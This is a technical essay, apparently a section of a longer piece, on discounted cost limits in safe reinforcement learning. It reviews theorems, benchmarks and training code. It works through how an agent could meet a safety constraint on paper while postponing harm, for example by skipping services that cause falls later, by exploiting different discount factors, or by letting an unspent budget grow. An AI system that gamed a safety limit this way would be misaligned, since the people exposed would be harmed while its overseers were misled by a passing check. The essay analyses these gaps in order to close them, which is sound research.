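The discounted limit often can't hold at every safe state because, as Yun and colleagues note, a safe set can contain states from which no permitted action will prevent a violation. A humanoid that is toppling over with its base at 0.70 metres is still above its 0.67-metre height limit, but it will almost certainly fall below that height, so its f is close to 1 under any policy. The designer has to pick a smaller set of recoverable states, apply the discounted limit there, and count leaving that set as the failure. The bounds then apply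 to the time before the robot leaves the smaller set. A standard constrained problem doesn't impose the limit at every state in a set, since it averages the cost over starting states only.

### A guarantee up to a chosen horizon

Paternain and colleagues turn the exponential cap into a design rule. They count every unsafe step, including those after the first, and write the constraint as a floor on safe steps:

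Σ γ^t P(safe at step t) ≥ (1 − δ + ε) / (1−γ).

Here 1−δ is the desired safety level and ε is an extra margin. They point out that without the margin, the constraint is necessary for safety at that level but not sufficient. For δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the constraint without a margin allows a discounted total of 1 unsafe step. Policy B meets this limit even if its robot never gets up after its fall at step 459, because its total is then 0.99. A constraint set for 99% safety can therefore accept a robot that always falls within ten seconds.

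Their Theorem 2 chooses the margin ε = δ(1 − γ^T(1−γ)). Since the weights γ^t add up to 1/(1−γ), the constraint then becomes

Σ γ^t P(unsafe at step t) ≤ δγ^T.

Paternain and colleagues prove that any policy satisfying this constraint stays safe through step T with probability at least 1−δ. They drop all the terms after step T, which can't increase the sum. Every remaining weight is at least γ^T, so dividing by γ^T shows that the unweighted probabilities of being unsafe at steps 0 to T add up to at most δ. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed that sum.

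The theorem also guarantees that some policy will satisfy the constraint if there is a policy that stays safe *for ever* with probability at least 1 − γ^T(1−γ)δ. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, that policy's chance of ever failing can be at most about 4 in a billion. So a guarantee for 20 seconds of walking assumes that a robot could walk for ever. If failure is eventually certain under every policy, the probability of staying safe for ever is zero, and the assumption is false for every horizon T.

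Paternain and colleagues use this assumption only to show that the constraint is feasible. The guarantee holds for any policy that satisfies the constraint, and a policy can satisfy it without being safe forever, because the discount gives very late failures negligible weight. A designer who faces persistent unbounded noise can therefore keep the guarantee but has to establish feasibility another way, for example by finding a policy that satisfies the constraint.

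With the numbers above, and assuming that a fallen robot never gets up, a robot that always falls at step 1,917 (38 seconds after the start) satisfies the constraint. A robot with a constant hazard satisfies it only if its mean time to failure is at least 14.5 years. If its mean time to failure is ten years, it violates the constraint, even though its chance of falling in the first 20 seconds is less than one in ten million. Both results are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees 99% safety only for the first 20 seconds.

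Paternain and colleagues set γ to 0.95, which gives an assumed lifetime of 20 steps, and trained an agent to cross a square arena to a goal while avoiding five obstacles, each with a required safety level of 0.999. Over 500 evaluation runs, the trained policy was safer than required. The constraint can't explain much of the safety late in a run, because without the extra margin, a level of 0.999 allows a discounted total of 0.02, and the resulting cap on the probability of hitting a given obstacle reaches 1 after 76 steps.

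### Systems that nobody resets

*Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) extends the theorem to systems that cannot be reset to their starting state after each trial, such as a live production system. Its algorithm runs the system for a geometrically distributed number of steps, estimates the reward and safety totals from the system's current state, updates the policy and continues without a reset. Proposition 1 restates the earlier guarantee that, if some policy is safe forever, the solution of the constrained problem is safe up to time T with probability at least 1−δ.

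The constant in the proposition seems to be a misprint. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues require the discounted number of safe steps to be at least

(1 − δ[1 − γ^T(1−γ)]) / (1−γ),

whereas the theorem of Paternain and colleagues leads to

(1 − δγ^T(1−γ)) / (1−γ).

The printed version becomes easier to satisfy as T grows, which can't be right, because a longer guarantee should be at least as hard to meet. For γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and T = 1,000, it allows a discounted total of almost exactly 1 unsafe step, while the correct version allows 4.3 × 10^-7. Policy B would meet the printed condition for being 99% safe up to step 1,000, even though it lies on the ground from step 459 onwards.

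The assumption about safety for ever is also hard to reconcile with the paper's other assumptions. To show that estimates from different states are similar enough to learn from, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume that the system is *ergodic*, meaning roughly that it forgets where it started. One of their results, for systems with finitely many states, requires that under every policy the system spends a positive share of its time in each state in the long run. If any of those states is unsafe, the system is certain to enter it eventually.

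Their test has the same problem. An agent moves about an arena, and at each step the policy adds Gaussian noise of a fixed size to its movement in order to explore. From any position there is some chance, however small, that the agent will jump into an obstacle, so none of the policies they consider could avoid the obstacles forever.

In that test, the required safety level was 0.99, with γ = 0.95, and the agent reached its goal after about 750 steps. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues report the safety level as the share of steps so far that the agent spent in the safe set, and this share stayed above 0.99 throughout. But the agent entered unsafe regions a few times, so the run failed by their own definition of safety, which requires the whole path to stay in the safe set. A system that runs indefinitely can keep its share of safe steps high while failing repeatedly.

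### A fixed horizon and a discount together

Mestres and colleagues avoid the assumption about safety for ever by ending the sum at the last step of the episode, T. This leads to the cap of κδ described earlier, where κ is the average of 1/γ^t over the episode. They also give a simpler bound on the excess over δ:

δ(κ−1) ≤ δT(1−γ) / (2γ^T).

They summarise this as a violation of order δT(1−γ), which vanishes as γ approaches 1. That is correct for a fixed T, but the γ^T in the denominator matters at realistic settings. For the humanoid, with 500 steps, δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, half of δT(1−γ) is 0.25, while the actual excess, δ(κ−1), is 2.9. The approximation is good only if T(1−γ) is well below 1, meaning that the episode is much shorter than the assumed lifetime, but here the episode is five times as long.

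The drone is a more extreme case. It also trains in ten-second episodes, but its policy acts 100 times a second, so an episode has 1,000 steps. That makes κ about 2,300, compared with about 30 for the humanoid, and with δ = 0.05 the cap on the failure probability is 115. Raising γ lowers the cap sharply. If the humanoid's γ were 0.999, κ would be 1.3 and the cap would be 13%, close to the intended 10%.

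Their correction, which divides each step's share δ/(T+1) of the permitted failure probability by κ, turns that share into

δγ^T(1−γ) / (1−γ^(T+1)).

Multiplying this by the sum of the weights, (1−γ^(T+1))/(1−γ), gives a limit of δγ^T on the discounted number of unsafe steps. The theorem of Paternain and colleagues has the same limit, but here the sum ends at T. For the humanoid, the limit is 0.00066. A fall after the episode ends is not counted, so the constraint can be feasible even if every robot falls eventually.

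With γ = 1 there would be no excess to correct, but Mestres and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99 because they found it worked better in practice with a smoothed cost. The smoothed cost gives the robot a small credit at each safe step, which shrinks to zero as the robot nears the edge of the safe set. The learner therefore gets a signal that the robot is close to failure before it fails.

The failure probability can also be constrained directly, but *Generalized Constraint for Probabilistic Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Paternain, 2024) explains why this is difficult over long horizons. Whether a run counts as safe depends on every step in it, so the learner gets only one yes or no per episode, and its estimates of which actions caused failures are very noisy. A sum of step-by-step costs is easier to learn from, but without a discount it is stricter than the requirement it replaces,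 so the policy may give up some reward. Chen and colleagues prove that this loss is at most λδT/(T+1), where λ measures how much reward the agent could gain by loosening the limit.

Chen and Paternain propose a compromise. They slide a window of n+1 consecutive steps along the episode, which gives T+1−n windows, and count those in which every step is safe. If the expected number of fully safe windows is at least T+1−n−δ, the probability of failing in the episode is at most δ, again because the chance of at least one unsafe window can't exceed the expected number of unsafe windows. Setting n = 0 gives the ordinary undiscounted count, and n = T gives the failure probability itself. On six simulated tasks, they report that intermediate values of n balance reward and safety better than either extreme. The method uses no discount, so a failure at the last step counts as much as one at the first.

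Something similar may explain why the robots of Mestres and colleagues were much safer than the κδ cap suggests. During training, their algorithm collects short segments, 32 steps long for the walking humanoid, and adds up the discounted costs from each step to the end of the segment rather than over a whole episode. It averages these sums over all steps and all simulated robots. A segment can come from any part of an episode, so the weight on a fall depends on its position in the segment and hardly at all on how long the robot has been walking, and a fall in the ninth second counts about as much as one in the first.

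The training procedure used by Mestres and colleagues effectively sets a limit of roughly 1 unsafe step in 5,000 across the whole episode. Over 500 steps that is an average of 0.1 unsafe steps, which would cap the failure probability at about 10%, as intended. This is approximate, because falls near the end of a segment get more weight than falls near its beginning, and they acknowledge several other biases in their estimates. Even so, their good results provide little evidence of how a policy would behave if the algorithm actually discounted late falls from the start of each episode.

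## Can an agent satisfy the limit by postponing harm?

An agent can lower its discounted cost by making harm rarer or by delaying it. At γ = 0.99, delaying a failure by 69 steps lowers the discounted cost about as much as halving the failure's probability. A discounted limit therefore allows late harm, as the example of Policy B showed. Whether an agent has a reason to seek late harm depends on when the matching benefit arrives and how it is discounted.

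### Benefit now, harm later

Suppose the humanoid earns a little extra reward whenever it skips a service, because it can keep walking, but each skipped service causes a fall 500 steps later. The reward is immediate and counts in full, while the fall is discounted to 0.99^500, or about 0.0066. A cost limit of 0.01 therefore allows the humanoid to skip the service and fall in every run.

Skipping more services adds almost nothing to the discounted total. If a service is due every 500 steps, starting at step 0, and the robot skips them all, it falls every ten seconds forever. With a cost of 1 per fall, the discounted total is 0.0066/(1−0.0066), which still rounds to 0.0066.

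The result is different if benefit and harm arrive together. Suppose a violation at step t earns a reward b and costs 1 at the same step. If λ is the weight on cost, the violation adds

γ^t b − λγ^t = γ^t (b − λ)

to the agent's score. The sign doesn't depend on t, so a violation that isn't worth committing at step 0 isn't worth committing at step 1,000 either. With equal discount factors, the agent gains nothing by moving the whole package to a later date.

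The agent doesn't lose anything by postponing harm either. One policy might violate at step 0 in 1% of runs, and another at step 459 in every run. Both use up about 0.01 of the limit and earn about 0.01b in discounted reward, but the second commits 100 times as many violations. Piunovskiy (2006), in *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes*, analyzes a similar case, a queue with one server. Fast service costs extra, and there is a limit on the expected discounted spending on it. Each customer who arrives while the server is busy is lost and incurs a penalty. If penalties and spending have the same discount factor and the limit is tight enough to matter, many policies are optimal, and they differ in how much fast service they use early on.

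An agent can even put off a cost forever. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a robot starts at position 0 on a line and has to reach position 5. Each step takes it one place left or right, and a step from position x costs x+1. Stepping left from 0 leaves it in place. Walking straight to the goal costs 1+2+3+4+5 = 15, and nothing after that. Staying at 0 costs 1 per step forever, which adds up to infinity without discounting but only 1/(1−γ) with it. For γ = 0.9, staying costs 10 and walking costs 11.4, so under the optimal discounted policy the robot never leaves 0. The same happens for any γ below about 0.916.

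Their Proposition 3 generalizes this point. If the robot can reach the goal at finite cost, but some policy would send it round a loop, then there are step costs and a discount factor for which the optimal discounted policy loops forever and has infinite undiscounted cost. The proposition doesn't show how often realistic costs have this effect. With γ = 0.99, the robot in the example walks to the goal. But if a longer line puts the goal 15 moves away, staying put has a lower discounted cost than walking there, even at 0.99 (100 against 109).

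Georgiev and colleagues' robot minimises its cost and has no separate constraint, but a discounted limit can go wrong in the same way. On the original line, with γ = 0.9, a limit of 10.5 allows the policy that stays at 0 forever but rules out the one that reaches the goal.

### Two discount factors, two lifetimes

Reward and cost don't have to share a discount factor. *Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (Chang, 2023), for example, uses a separate factor for each. Each factor implies a stopping time, so using different factors means assuming two different run lengths for the same machine. With a reward factor γ_r = 0.999 and a cost factor γ_c = 0.99, the agent's reward counts for 1,000 steps on average, but the harm it does counts for only 100.

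This creates a reason to wait even when benefit and harm arrive together. The *shadow price* of the limit is the extra discounted reward the agent could earn per unit of extra limit. It is also the right value for λ, the weight on cost. Suppose a violation earns b and the shadow price of the harm it does is 10b. At step 0 the violation is a bad bargain. At step t it pays if

0.999^t b > 0.99^t × 10b,

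which means that (0.999/0.99)^t > 10, or

t > ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.99) = 254.4.

The agent therefore benefits from violations from step 255 onward, about five seconds into the humanoid's run. Increasing the penalty only delays this point. With a penalty of 1,000 times the reward, it comes at step 764.

In a complete problem, the cost limit determines the shadow price. Suppose the agent can violate at any step, and each violation gives a reward of b and a cost of 1. Later violations earn more reward per unit of discounted cost, so the best plan allocates the limit to the latest steps first. With a limit of d = 0.01, the agent behaves safely up to step 915, violates at step 916 with probability 0.58, and violates at every step from 917 on, which brings its discounted cost to exactly 0.01. Although the shadow price is about 4,000 times b, the agent is unsafe for all but the first 18 seconds of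 operation.

This plan has the form that Feinberg and Shwartz (1995) found in *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* for problems in which the objective and the constraints have different discount factors. They prove that if any policy satisfies the constraints, some optimal policy is deterministic and *stationary* from a certain step onward, meaning that its choice depends on the current state but not on the step number. Before that step, the policy may depend on the time and may randomise, but randomising adds no more extra actions than there are constraints. The example above has one constraint and randomises at one step.

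Intuitively, the term with the largest discount factor eventually outweighs all the others, so from then on the agent may as well optimise that term alone. If that term is the reward, the agent ignores the cost late in the run. If it is the cost, the agent does best to spend its limit early. Piunovskiy proves this second case for an extreme version of the queue, in which the penalties are discounted, the spending isn't, and the spending limit must hold in every run. The only optimal policy is to use fast service whenever a customer is present until the money runs out.

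A policy needs a way to track elapsed time to exploit the gap between two discount factors. A controller that receives only joint angles and speeds can't distinguish step 255 from step 5. It needs a step counter or a state variable that indicates elapsed time, such as battery charge or joint temperature. Skipping the service doesn't require a clock, because the harm always comes 500 steps after the choice.

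### An unspent limit grows

Suppose an agent has incurred no cost in its first t steps. Let F be its expected cost from step t on, discounted as if step t were the start. Seen from step 0, that cost is worth γ^t F, so the original constraint only requires that

F ≤ d/γ^t.

The permitted future cost grows exponentially while the agent behaves well. With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.01:

| Cost-free steps | Time at 50 steps a second | Permitted future cost |
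|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 0.01 |
| 100 | 2 s | 0.027 |
| 459 | 9.2 s | 1.01 |
| 917 | 18.3 s | 101 |

After 100 steps, the remainder is 2.7 times the original limit. After 459 steps, it is large enough to allow a certain, immediate failure. After 917 steps, it exceeds 100, which is the discounted cost of being unsafe at every step forever, so the constraint no longer restricts the agent.

Like policy B, an agent that relies on this growing remainder can satisfy the constraint at the start and break it later. If an inspector checked the robot at step 100 against the original limit of 0.01, a policy set to use its full remainder of 0.027 would fail. The robot that skipped its service at step 0 fails even sooner. Its discounted cost starts at 0.0066 and passes 0.01 at step 42, less than a second into the run. If the fall is already unavoidable by then, the inspector finds the problem too late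 to prevent it.

If the limit is renewed at every step, the agent with two discount factors keeps making new plans to behave safely for another 915 steps and violate after that. If it always follows the first step of its latest plan, it never reaches the violations. Renewing the limit can therefore prevent postponement that depends on a clock, but it doesn't prevent the skipped service, because the harm from skipping it looks small at the only moment when the robot can still choose.

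### When the best plan stops being best

Under Bellman's principle of optimality, the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. Most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on this principle. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the principle can fail when there is a limit on the expected share of time spent in certain states. His example has no discounting, but it helps explain why the remainder grows.

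*On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) gives an example in which the expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%. From the starting state, the process has a 50% chance of entering a region where it spends 20% of its time in bad states, regardless of the agent's actions. Otherwise it reaches a state y, where the agent chooses between action a, which earns $10 per step, and action b, which earns $20 per step but leads to bad states 10% of the time.

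Action b is allowed when judged from y alone, and it earns twice the reward of a. But choosing b brings the overall share, measured from the start, to 0.5 × (20% + 10%) = 15%, which is too high. The only permitted policy therefore chooses a at y, because of harm in a region that the process can no longer enter once it reaches y.

Chong and colleagues answer that the policy is still optimal at y, but for a different limit. The uncontrollable region has used up part of the allowance, leaving 5% at y. The adjustment can also loosen a limit. In their lottery example, a person may be broke for at most 30% of the time on average. If the person loses the lottery, which is very likely, the best permitted choice leaves them broke 20% of the time. The unused allowance goes to the unlikely case of a win and is divided by the probability of winning. If that probability is 1%, the limit after a win is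 (30% − 0.99 × 20%) / 0.01 = 1,020%, so the winner may squander everything.

A discounted limit gives late harm little weight because, in the equivalent model with a stopped state, the process is still running at step t with probability only γ^t. If the agent has used none of its limit d before step t, it can cause discounted harm of up to d/γ^t from then on and still satisfy the constraint. But the real robot doesn't stop at random, so it reaches a late step such as step 917 in every run unless something else stops it.

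Haviv preferred constraints that must hold in every run instead of on average. In his example, no policy can satisfy such a constraint, because half of all runs enter the region where 20% of states are bad. Chong and colleagues suggested limiting only the harm that a decision can affect, which here means the harm that follows a or b. The agent would then choose b both from the start and from y, but the overall share of bad states would be 15%, more than the original limit allowed.

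*On Bellman's principle of optimality and Reinforcement learning* (2023) examines this problem in safe reinforcement learning, for an agent that must reach a target while keeping the probability of entering an unsafe set low. Like Haviv's example, such a problem always has separate regions where a run can end up. The paper recasts the problem as a zero-sum game and solves it with an iterative method similar to Shapley's.

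Chang instead changes the constraint so that it applies in every state. The designer supplies a reference policy, and from every state the agent's discounted cost must be no higher than that policy's. One way to ensure this is to allow an action only if its immediate cost plus the discounted cost of following the reference policy afterwards is no higher than the reference policy's discounted cost from that state. A policy that takes only these actions passes whenever an inspector checks it, because the limit in a given state never changes. It may earn less reward than the best policy that meets the limit, and it inherits the reference policy's faults, so if the reference policy skips services, the agent may skip them too.

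### The remaining limit as part of the state

An agent can also track how much of its limit remains. For problems in which the discounted cost must stay below d in every run, Piunovskiy adds this remainder to the state. It starts at d, and at each step the agent subtracts the cost it has just incurred and divides the result by the cost's discount factor. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) uses the same update in deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network represents the policy. When the remainder falls below zero, the algorithm replaces the usual task cost with a large penalty. With these changes, the agent can use any standard learning method, and its policy can become more careful as the remainder shrinks.

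Sootla and colleagues allow separate discount factors for the task and for safety. If the safety factor γ_c is below 1, the remaining safety budget after t steps without costs is d/γ_c^t, so the policy can work out t from it. The agent then has the information it needs to exploit a difference between the two factors.

Requiring the limit to hold in every run doesn't remove the incentive to delay. Policy B would still meet the limit, because its discounted cost is the same in every run. Under persistent unbounded noise, however, no policy can meet it in every run, because failure before step 459 always has a positive probability. Piunovskiy warns that constraints of this kind often have no solution.

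A growing remainder doesn't always make waiting worthwhile. Piunovskiy shows that if the discount factor for the queue's penalties is at most 1/2, spending as early as possible is optimal whatever the discount factor for spending. This is probably because all later steps together then count for no more than the present one.

In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) disagree with Sootla and colleagues about separate discount factors. They point out that Sauté RL merges reward and cost into one signal, so one of its discount factors is used to update the remainder and the other to add up the modified reward. They prefer a single discount factor for all signals as a design choice, and don't claim to show that separate factors cause harm. They note that their framework could also use separate factors.

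Their more relevant change is to stop discounting the running total of past costs, although they still discount the agent's estimate of future costs. One reason they give is that benchmark limits apply to the undiscounted cost of an episode, so an undiscounted total shows how much of the limit is left. The other is that repeated division by γ inflates early costs, so the agent has to learn how to act over a much wider range of values. At γ = 0.99, one unit of cost at the start becomes about 23,000 units after 1,000 steps. They leave open whether there is also a principled reason to prefer the undiscounted total.

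Without discounting, waiting no longer multiplies the allowance. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) divides the unspent budget by the number of steps left in a fixed-length mission and blocks any action whose cost exceeds that share. If the first half of the mission incurs no cost, the basic share per step doubles, but the total still can't exceed the original budget. For systems that run indefinitely, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) keeps a similar undiscounted total for an average-cost constraint, where unused allowance builds up in proportion to time.

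### Has anyone seen an agent do this?

None of these works reports a trained agent that postponed harm because of a discounted limit. The thresholds at steps 255, 459 and 917 and the growth of the remainder follow arithmetically from the definitions. The results of Feinberg and Shwartz, Haviv, Piunovskiy, and Georgiev and colleagues are theorems and constructed examples.

The experiments with Sauté RL could not have shown an agent satisfying the limit by postponing harm, because Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount factor to 1 in all of them, so the remaining safety budget could not grow. They also write that this budget, scaled to start at 1, always stays between 0 and 1. That is true at their setting until the agent exceeds the budget, but with a discount factor of 0.99, the remaining budget would reach 2.7 after 100 steps with no safety cost.

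Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested a discounted running total on simulated robots that have to reach goals while avoiding hazards. This variant performed substantially worse than every other one they tried, but they compared only the total reward and cost of whole episodes, not the steps at which the costs occurred. It may have done worse simply because the agent had to learn a wider range of values.

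There is some evidence that trained agents exploit limits that apply only to average harm. Sootla and colleagues found that, when balancing a double pendulum, agents trained with two standard algorithms met the limit on average by keeping harm low from some starting positions while putting the task ahead of safety from others. These agents shifted harm between starting positions rather than from early steps to late ones, but the limit allowed both because it applied only to the average.

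Common training methods may also weaken the incentive. The humanoid's algorithm gives late falls about the same weight as early ones, so an agent trained with it has little reason to wait for a particular step. It could still learn to skip services, because a fall 500 steps after the decision has almost no weight wherever the step count begins.

Researchers could test this directly by giving an agent a step counter, training it once with γ_c = 0.99 and once with no discount on the cost, and recording violations by step over runs much longer than 100 steps. The task would need some actions that earn reward immediately but cause harm several hundred steps later, since an agent can't postpone harm that always follows right after its cause.

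## When does the assumed lifetime match the real deployment?

Suppose a research raft drifts across an ocean and resets its sail once a day. Every day it has a 1% chance of sinking in a storm, whatever it does with the sail. The only harm it can do is hit a ship, which it can't do once it has sunk. With γ = 0.99, the assumed stopping time is the raft's real last day afloat, and the discounted failure probability is the real probability that the raft ever hits a ship. A cost limit of 0.01 then caps that probability at 1%.

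Even postponed harm is acceptable here. A sailing policy that would steer every raft still afloat on day 459 into a collision scores 0.0099 and correctly passes, because 99% of the rafts sink before then.

The raft's daily risk of sinking is an *inherent* discount in Dewanto and Gallagher's terms, as opposed to an *artificial* one that the designer adds for convenience. They also count the time value of rewards as inherent, for example when inflation or interest makes later money worth less. That could justify discounting a repair bill, but only slightly. At 5% interest a year and 50 steps a second, 1−γ is about 3 × 10^-11. With γ = 0.99 at the same speed, a euro due in one second would be worth 61 cents now. Reinhardt and colleagues also consider the financial interpretation and conclude, as they do for lifetimes, that γ should be extremely close to 1. Interest rates are a poor reason to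 discount injuries, since a later fall hurts just as much.

### What has to be true of the stop

The raft meets three conditions:

- nothing the agent does affects when the stop comes;
- the stop comes at the rate that γ implies;
- after the stop, nobody is exposed to the risk any more.

Independence fails if the raft can steer around storms, or if its owner recalls it whenever it gets close to a ship. Withdrawing the raft after its first collision is harmless if the discounted sum counts only the first failure, because stopping afterward can't change the total. If the sum counts every unsafe step, it includes some harm that the withdrawal prevents, so it is too high.

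A wrong stopping rate can make a policy look far safer than it is. The humanoid with a one-in-10,000 chance of falling at each step passes a limit of 0.01 at γ = 0.99, which corresponds to an assumed lifetime of two seconds. If the robot works for a year and someone stands it up after every fall, it falls about 158,000 times.

Setting γ too high is safe. The discounted failure probability rises with γ, so a policy that passes with too high a γ would also pass with the right one. Even if the real lifetime isn't geometric, the real expected cost is never higher than the discounted cost as long as the real chance of still running at each step t is never higher than γ^t.

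No γ below 1 satisfies that inequality for a machine with a fixed service life, because the machine is certain to run until its last day. A suitable γ can come close to satisfying it. Reinhardt and colleagues chose γ so that their hourly process has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Every cost within those 20 years then has a weight of at least 0.7, so the undiscounted total over the period is at most the discounted total divided by 0.7. If the limit on the discounted total is lowered by 30%, the undiscounted total stays within the original limit for a machine that always lasts exactly 20 years. With γ = 0.99 per hour, the same correction would divide the limit by a number with 765 digits.

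If the assumed lifetime is a few times longer than the real one, a limit on discounted cost is nearly an ordinary limit on total harm, and it keeps the mathematical convenience of a discounted sum. This is probably the best general argument for discounting the cost.

For strict safety requirements, Reinhardt and colleagues assign an infinite cost to leaving the permitted set rather than relying on γ. This cost stays infinite under any positive weight, so a policy with finite cost exists only if the system can stay in the permitted set forever. In their example, a controller buys and sells energy to keep a store between empty and full despite random imbalances. They cut the Gaussian disturbance off at one standard deviation, so the controller always has an action that keeps the store within its limits. Without the cutoff, every policy would have an infinite cost.

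### Robots that are replaced, and harm that stays behind

Now suppose a warehouse keeps one humanoid robot on duty at all times. Each robot retires after a random period with a mean of one year, for reasons unrelated to its behaviour, and the designer sets γ to match. The policy just meets a limit of 0.01, so 1% of robots fall before they retire. Whenever one retires, an identical robot with the same policy replaces it.

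The limit is accurate for each robot, but the warehouse workers are exposed to all of them. The chance that at least one robot has fallen is 9.6% after ten robots and 63% after a hundred. To find the average wait for the first fall, write p for the discounted failure probability of one robot. A robot works for an average of (1−p)/(1−γ) steps before it either falls or retires, because

Σ P(τ > t) P(N ≥ t) = Σ γ^t P(τ > t) = (1 − E[γ^τ]) / (1−γ).

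On average it takes 1/p robots to produce a fall. The mean wait is therefore

(1−p) / (p(1−γ)),

which is 99 assumed lifetimes for p = 0.01, or 99 years in this warehouse. A company with a thousand such posts would see about ten falls a year.

So when identical units replace one another, the discounted limit controls how often failures happen. That can be a good requirement, but describing it as "at most a 1% chance of failure" is misleading. The same limit may also suit one person and not another. A one-day visitor to the warehouse has almost no exposure to later robots, while someone who works there for 30 years is exposed to about 30 of them.

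The calculation assumes that each new robot starts afresh. This is reasonable for policy B, whose falls come from an overheated joint, because a new robot's joints are cool. The assumption fails if the danger is in the building and carries over from one robot to the next. For example, if the robots gradually wear the floor smooth, each one starts on a more slippery floor than the last and is more likely to fall before it retires.

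In the equivalent model without discounting, the designer can represent replacement by sending the probability 1−γ to the starting state instead of the stopped state. The process then never ends, and if every robot has some chance of falling, the expected number of falls grows without limit. The designer has to choose a period over which to count falls, or limit the number per year.

Harm can also outlast the robot that caused it. Suppose a humanoid leaks lubricant onto a staircase, the company scraps the robot, and someone slips a month later. Even if the company scraps robots at the assumed rate and independently of their behaviour, the sum omits this injury because it happens after the stop. The designer can correct this by counting the expected cost of later injuries at the step when the leak happens.

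### Why designers choose a smaller γ anyway

Even Reinhardt and colleagues use γ = 0.99 in their energy example. Dewanto and Gallagher explain what designers gain from an artificial discount.

One benefit of discounting is that it helps algorithms converge. Many algorithms repeatedly update their estimate of each state's value from the estimates for the next states. With discounting, each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by γ or less. At γ = 0.99, 459 rounds guarantee a hundredfold reduction in that error. With an assumed lifetime of one year at 50 steps a second, the same guarantee requires about 7 billion rounds. Without a discount, the method may not converge.

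Discounting also reduces noise when an algorithm learns from sample runs and has to estimate which actions caused which results. A small γ gives little weight to distant events, most of which are largely unrelated to the current action. The estimates therefore vary less from sample to sample, but they are biased because they leave out some real effects. Finally, discounted methods work whatever the long-run structure of the problem, whereas average-reward methods require knowing, or assuming, whether every policy eventually settles into a single set of recurring states.

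Dewanto and Gallagher have reservations about artificial discounting. They show that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, learns more slowly when γ is high and ends up with worse policies when γ is low. But there is a good argument that, for reward, γ needn't match the real lifetime. In a problem with finitely many states and actions, the same policy is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1, so raising γ past that threshold doesn't improve the best policy.

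That argument doesn't apply to safety limits, because a safety limit is a fixed bound on the discounted cost. Raising γ can make policy A exceed a limit it previously met, even though the robot's behavior hasn't changed.

If reward and cost share a γ, an engineer who adjusts it to make learning easier also changes the safety requirement. Suppose training is noisy and the engineer lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.95, leaving the limit on first failures at 0.01. For a robot with a constant hazard, the shortest permitted mean time to failure drops from 9,801 steps to 1,881, so the robot is allowed to fail about five times as often, even though nobody decided to permit that.

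Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, similarly argue that positive cost limits such as 25 mix up the problem specification with an algorithm setting. They accept limits on expected discounted cost for wear or battery use, but want a limit of zero wherever any violation is catastrophic. A zero limit doesn't depend on γ but, as before, no policy can meet it under persistent unbounded noise.

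### What does a limit of 25 mean?

The limit that Wagner and colleagues cite comes from *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of simulated robot tasks. The paper defines the constraint as a limit on the discounted cost over an infinite horizon. For the constrained algorithms, it uses γ = 0.99 and a cost limit of 25. The standard episode has 1,000 steps.

If 25 is the limit on the plain, undiscounted cost of an episode, it allows 0.025 per step on average. For costs spread evenly over time, the discounted total is then 0.025 × 100 = 2.5. If 25 is instead the limit on the discounted total, as the definition states, it allows ten times as much:

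| Meaning of the limit | Cost per step | Cost per episode | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per episode, undiscounted | 0.025 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 25 in discounted terms | 0.25 | 250 | 25 |

The factor of ten holds only if the costs are evenly spread. Twenty-five unsafe steps in a row add 22 to the discounted total if they come at the start of the episode, and 0.001 if they come at the end. An agent that behaves safely until step 138 and unsafely at every step after that meets a discounted limit of 25, even though it takes 862 unsafe steps in the episode.

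In practice, the published results use undiscounted costs. Ji and colleagues report costs as high as 981 for algorithms that ignore the constraint. If each step costs at most 1, a discounted total can't exceed 100, so these must be undiscounted totals. The paper nevertheless uses the same symbol for them as for the discounted cost in its definition. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), which describes a software library for safe reinforcement learning, likewise compares a target of 25 with costs of up to 960. It notes that some methods score exactly 25.00 because they end the episode once the cost passes the permitted range.

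Training uses both quantities. In its code for one common algorithm, OmniSafe first adjusts λ, the weight on cost, using the average episode cost, where each episode's cost is the undiscounted sum of its step costs. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, λ rises when the cost is above the limit and falls when it is below, but never goes below zero. Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for the library released with Safety-Gymnasium, describes the same kind of update, with an episode cost of 50 as its example.

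To change the policy, the program then estimates each action's *advantage*, which is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's usual choice in that state. It estimates separate advantages for reward and cost, and subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage. In the Safety-Gymnasium experiments, these estimates do use γ = 0.99.

The limit of 25 therefore applies to the average undiscounted cost per episode, and γ affects only how the algorithm attributes costs to actions. This is much better than discounting the limit itself, but if skipping a service causes a fall 500 steps later, the cost advantage includes only 0.0066 of the fall. λ keeps rising as long as the episode cost is over the limit, so in principle the agent will eventually stop skipping services. But λ has to be about 152 times as large as it would be without the discount, and that full weight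 also applies to immediate costs. The agent may become far too cautious about small, immediate risks before it learns to avoid the delayed one. Falls after step 1,000 don't count at all, since the episode has ended.

A program that limits discounted cost must first convert the limit of 25 to a discounted one. OmniSafe does this in its version of Sauté RL, the method that adds the remaining budget to the state. For an episode of T steps, it multiplies the budget by (1−γ^T)/(1−γ) and divides by T. With γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, this turns 25 into 2.5. Someone who implemented the benchmark's written definition without this step would train agents to a limit ten times too loose.

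### When nobody knows the stopping rate

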